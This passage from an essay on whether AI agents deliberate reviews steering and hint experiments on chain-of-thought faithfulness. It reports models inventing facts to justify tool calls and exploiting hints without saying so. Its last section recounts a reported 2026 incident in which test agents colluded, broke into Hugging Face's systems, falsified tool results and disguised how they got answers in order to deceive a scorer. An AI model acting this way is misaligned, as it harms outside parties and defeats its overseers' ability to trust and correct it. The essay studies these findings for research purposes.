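Pushing the networks in a direction taken from an unrelated true-or-false task reversed nothing, so disturbing them was not enough by itself to produce the effect.

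In one reversal, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark", and the only tool available set the volume. Without the push, Qwen reasoned that it could not play music and told the user so. With the push, it reasoned its way to setting the volume to 100. Two other language models, acting as judges, sorted the changed chains into types. Among the When2Call cases where a push had induced Qwen to call a tool, the judges agreed on the type in 58. In 53 of these, they found that Qwen had invented facts, settings or user wishes to support the call. In the other five, they found that it had mentioned an obstacle but dismissed it on weak grounds.

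These results show that a model can write a plausible case for something that an outside intervention made it do. They are weaker evidence that the choice is normally fixed before the reasoning begins, because the researchers continued the intervention while the model was reasoning.

The table also contains some evidence against the third version. With the strongest push, Qwen changed its response more often when it wrote out its reasoning than when it did not, for instance in 62 cases against 29. If the chain were only a commentary on a settled choice, it should have made no difference. It seems more likely that the push worked partly through what Qwen wrote. In another example, a user wanted a unisex salon in Pleasanton. Under a push against tools, Qwen began to worry about whether it also needed the name of the state, wrote nearly three times as much as before, and ended by asking for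 more details. (A longer text also gives the push more steps on which to act, so this isn't conclusive.)

*How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) suggests how the first version might work. It also finds a direction in the network that controls whether an agent calls a tool. The instructions surrounding every request create a standing tendency to call a tool, and the content of a particular request can suppress that tendency. An agent that cancels at once may simply be following this tendency because nothing in the traveller's message suppressed it.

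### Planting a hint

Another kind of experiment changes the model's input rather than its network. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours one answer. When the hint changed a model's answer to the suggested one, they checked whether the written reasoning mentioned using the hint. It did in 25 per cent of cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek-R1.

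They also trained models in settings where following a hint to a wrong answer earned a reward. The models learned to exploit the hint on more than 99 per cent of the questions, but in five of the six settings they mentioned it less than 2 per cent of the time.

*Lie to Me* (2026) repeats this kind of test on newer models and separates the chain of thought from the final answer that a user would read.

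| Model | Chains acknowledging the hint | Final answers acknowledging it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 97.8% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.8% | 5.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.5% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.3% | 79.9% |

The chains look much more faithful here than in the earlier study, even for DeepSeek-R1, which was in both. But mentioning a hint is easier than admitting to having relied on it, and the results depend heavily on what the graders accept. In *Lie to Me*, one grading method gave an overall faithfulness rate of 69.7 per cent, and another gave 82.6 per cent.

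If the agent uses a hint without acknowledging it, the reasons in its chain are not the whole explanation of its answer. The chain may still have contributed, just as the stocking shoppers may still have chosen despite being mistaken about their reasons. A difference between the chain and the answer matters more to the traveller in Lisbon. If the agent cancelled her booking because a clerk had added "I'd cancel this one" to it, the agent might mention the note in its chain but only the fee in its message to her.

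Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic came close to observing the third version in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They traced the steps inside Claude 3.5 Haiku when a user gave it a calculation too hard for it and suggested an answer. The model worked backwards from the suggested answer to an intermediate figure that would lead to it, then presented that figure as a step in the calculation. They also found that the same model planned ahead when writing verse, choosing a rhyme before writing the line that would end with it, so settling something before writing it down is not always a sign of pretence.

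### Responses that have lost their point

Like the overtrained rat, a language model can persist in a learned response that no longer makes sense. In a well-known riddle, a boy's father dies in a crash, and a surgeon says, "I can't operate, he's my son." The surgeon is the boy's mother. In 2025 Shelly Soffer and colleagues changed the riddle to state that the surgeon was the boy's father. Some models still answered that the surgeon must be his mother.

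This is more like the professor's walk to the closed door than the rat's pressing, because the researchers changed the situation rather than the value of an outcome. A closer equivalent to the rat experiment would be to train an agent to send the traveller a confirmation after every cancellation, and then tell it that she no longer reads that address. If it kept sending confirmations there, its training would explain this better than any aim of informing her. If it stopped, or found another way to reach her, it would show the sensitivity to outcomes that Dickinson looked for in rats. The agent would need to be free not to send the message, since an explicit order to send one would give it a reason to continue.

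### Keshet on sampling and commitment

In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) argues that no experiment of this kind could make a language model a responsible agent. In his view, a morally responsible agent must be able to commit itself to what it does. Its thoughts must mean something to *it*, and it must be able to regard its actions as its own, so that it can stand by them or disown them. A thermometer that shows 22°C in a colder room is faulty, but it isn't mistaken, because the reading means something only to the people who use it.

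Keshet thinks language models are like the thermometer in this respect. They have learned which tokens tend to follow which, and he sees no evidence that the tokens mean anything to them. When the same request produces a cancellation on Monday and a change of date on Tuesday, the difference comes from *sampling*, the random selection of tokens. The model has not considered two alternatives and committed itself to one. A written chain of thought is more tokens produced the same way. Some systems generate several chains and adopt the most common conclusion, but this counts the chains without evaluating them as competing reasons.

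He also says that a model does not own what it writes. It may write in one conversation that people ought to keep their promises, and in another write a defence of breaking them, without being able to reconcile the two positions or treat either as binding on itself.

Keshet is right that randomness isn't choice, but this supports his conclusion less than the title of his paper suggests. An engineer can set a model to take the most probable token every time. The agent would then treat identical requests identically, but this wouldn't change whether it can choose. In experiments by Esakkiraja and colleagues, probes could usually predict whether the model would call a tool before the sampling procedure had picked a single token of the reply. In those cases the random draws probably had little effect on whether it called one. So sampling isn't the main thing that determines whether the hotel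 loses its guest.

### The functionalist and compatibilist replies

Functionalists hold that a state is a belief or an intention because of its causal role, regardless of what the system is made of. Keshet answers that producing the same outputs from the same inputs doesn't make a system's states meaningful to it. But functionalists also consider what happens between input and output, so they can distinguish Hooker's robot from its look-alike even though the two gave the same answers.

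The experiments on chains of thought investigate these internal roles. A chain plays much of the role of deliberation when it compares the stated fee with the walk and, through that comparison, a change in the fee leads the agent to move the booking, but not when a model invents a reason to turn up the volume. The functionalist reply therefore holds for only some of what a model does, and nobody can tell which parts by reading the chain.

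A functionalist can also try to say what commitment is. In *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, Ferreira (2026) holds that agency depends on how a system's behaviour is organised over time. He requires perception, lasting intentions, some assessment of what matters in the situation, limits on what the system may do, and revision in light of results. A model that reasons fluently but keeps no lasting commitments does not meet these requirements. If the traveller's agent undertakes to spend no more than €200, and an hour later turns down a €220 room for that reason, it has something that works like a commitment. Ferreira offers a theory without experiments, and Keshet would deny that the undertaking meant anything to the agent. But this example is harder to dismiss than two unrelated conversations about promises.

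Compatibilists think that an action can be free even though earlier events caused it, as long as the process behind it responds to reasons. Keshet accepts this standard and says that models fail it because statistical correlations govern their behaviour. This conclusion is too hasty, because "statistical" describes how the network learned, and what it learned may still include responding to relevant facts. Without the push, Qwen declined to use the volume tool because no tool could play the song, which was a good reason. A push can override this response, but that doesn't show that the response was never there. Similarly, a hypnotised man who opens a window on cue may explain that the room was stuffy, but other people do open windows for that reason.

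The hints are a more serious problem for the compatibilist, because an irrelevant remark changed the network's answer even though no one had tampered with the network. But people are suggestible too, and the compatibilist only needs a model to respond to reasons well enough, not perfectly. So this reply also holds, at least against the claim that models *never* respond to reasons.

The experiments don't address Keshet's point about ownership, and Fenoglio (2026) explains in *Asymmetric Communication* why they could not. On his account, committing oneself means having a position in a practice where others can challenge what one says, impose sanctions and withdraw their trust. This is a standing, like being a party to a contract, so no test of a system's abilities can reveal it. When people deal with language models, only the people have this standing, though Fenoglio leaves open whether future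 institutions might extend it to machines. The Air Canada case fits his account well, since the chatbot's assurance about refunds bound the airline.

This argument doesn't depend on what a model can do, so no result about chains of thought can refute it, and it has little bearing on whether the agent in Lisbon weighed the fee against the walk. If acting in the strict sense means being answerable for one's own character, as Müller's reading of Aristotle suggests, then Keshet and Fenoglio have a strong case that the agent doesn't act. If acting requires only the ability to deliberate, in Aristotle's undemanding sense, they haven't shown that the agent doesn't act. Freire and colleagues' term "agentic tool" may be the best description of the agent for now. It means a system that pursues goals with some independence but takes those goals from people, and it implies nothing about responsibility.

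### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must break into software through one specified weakness. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to leave one another messages, and about 700 took part in breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating why. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could deceive it. Stealing the answers seems to have mattered less to them.

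The investigators had about 1,300 records of individual agents, including their chains of thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. Many of the agents had tasks that nobody could complete in the intended way. They soon worked out how to produce the codes that counted as proof of success. They believed, however, that the scorer would also read their records and disqualify them for cheating. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had not set up any such check, and an agent could have earned full marks just by submitting its code.

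The agents' false belief that the scorer was checking is the best evidence for their motive. Agents that wanted only the codes would have had no reason to continue once they had them. These agents went to great lengths to disguise how they had got the codes, which is hard to explain unless they thought the scorer was checking. Some agents that thought they were already disqualified also ran experiments likely to ruin their own attempts, in order to learn things that would help the rest. In one message urging an agent to do this, the sender argued that the agent had no score left to lose and could save hundreds of others.

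Taken alone, the chains of thought are weaker evidence, for the reasons given by the experiments on hints and pushes. The investigators also had to leave much of the reading to another OpenAI model, which often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about. At least 7 per cent of the records contained some falsified tool results, although the falsifications METR found were small tests. But the agents' conduct and messages point to the same motive as their chains, so the explanation doesn't depend entirely on what they wrote to themselves.

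The episode also included something like an uncontrolled devaluation experiment. One leading agent hoped that Hugging Face's systems were connected with the test, and it seemed to lose interest when other agents found no connection. Activity against Hugging Face fell sharply at about the same time. However, a large group of agents had also stopped running, for reasons METR could not discover, and the leading agent's record ends shortly afterwards.

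Other explanations concern training. In its technical report, OpenAI discusses *reward hacking*, which means earning a reward in a way the designers did not intend, and says that persistence is valuable in an agent but can make such problems worse. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, suspects the key is that the behaviour first appeared while OpenAI was training a new model. A reader of a post by one of the investigators on the blog Planned Obsolescence suggested a simpler explanation, that the system was trying very hard to complete its task and hiding information was a useful way to do it.

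None of these explanations rules out the motive that METR describes. Training explains why a rat presses levers, but the rat's desire for the pellet can still explain why it is pressing this one now. Even the reader's simpler suggestion is a claim about what the system was trying to do.

An explanation of this kind requires only that the agents have a goal, a mistaken representation of the obstacle, and behaviour that changes with what they find out. They need not be agents in the strict sense. In a modest form, a rat has a goal and behaviour that changes with what it finds out, and that would be enough for Dennett to take the intentional stance towards it.

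METR also reports that agents recognised the attack was outside their task and unethical, but joined in because they thought it would help the others, and that at least one refused. A comment on the forum LessWrong's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* quotes the passage in which the agent judges the activity malicious. If these considerations affected what the agents did, the agents were weighing reasons for and against, and meet the undemanding standard of deliberation. But the refusal might be a product of sampling, and the remarks about ethics might have had no effect on the agents that joined.

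To find out whether an agent's remarks about ethics affected its decision to join the attack, investigators would need to return it to the point just before it joined, run it many times, and vary the facts. In half the runs, Hugging Face could have given permission for the attack. If as many agents joined without permission as with it, the remarks would have made no difference to the decision. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to be able to run the models themselves and reproduce the models' behavior. Investigators could not do this here because OpenAI had deactivated the main model after the incident and closed it even to its own researchers.
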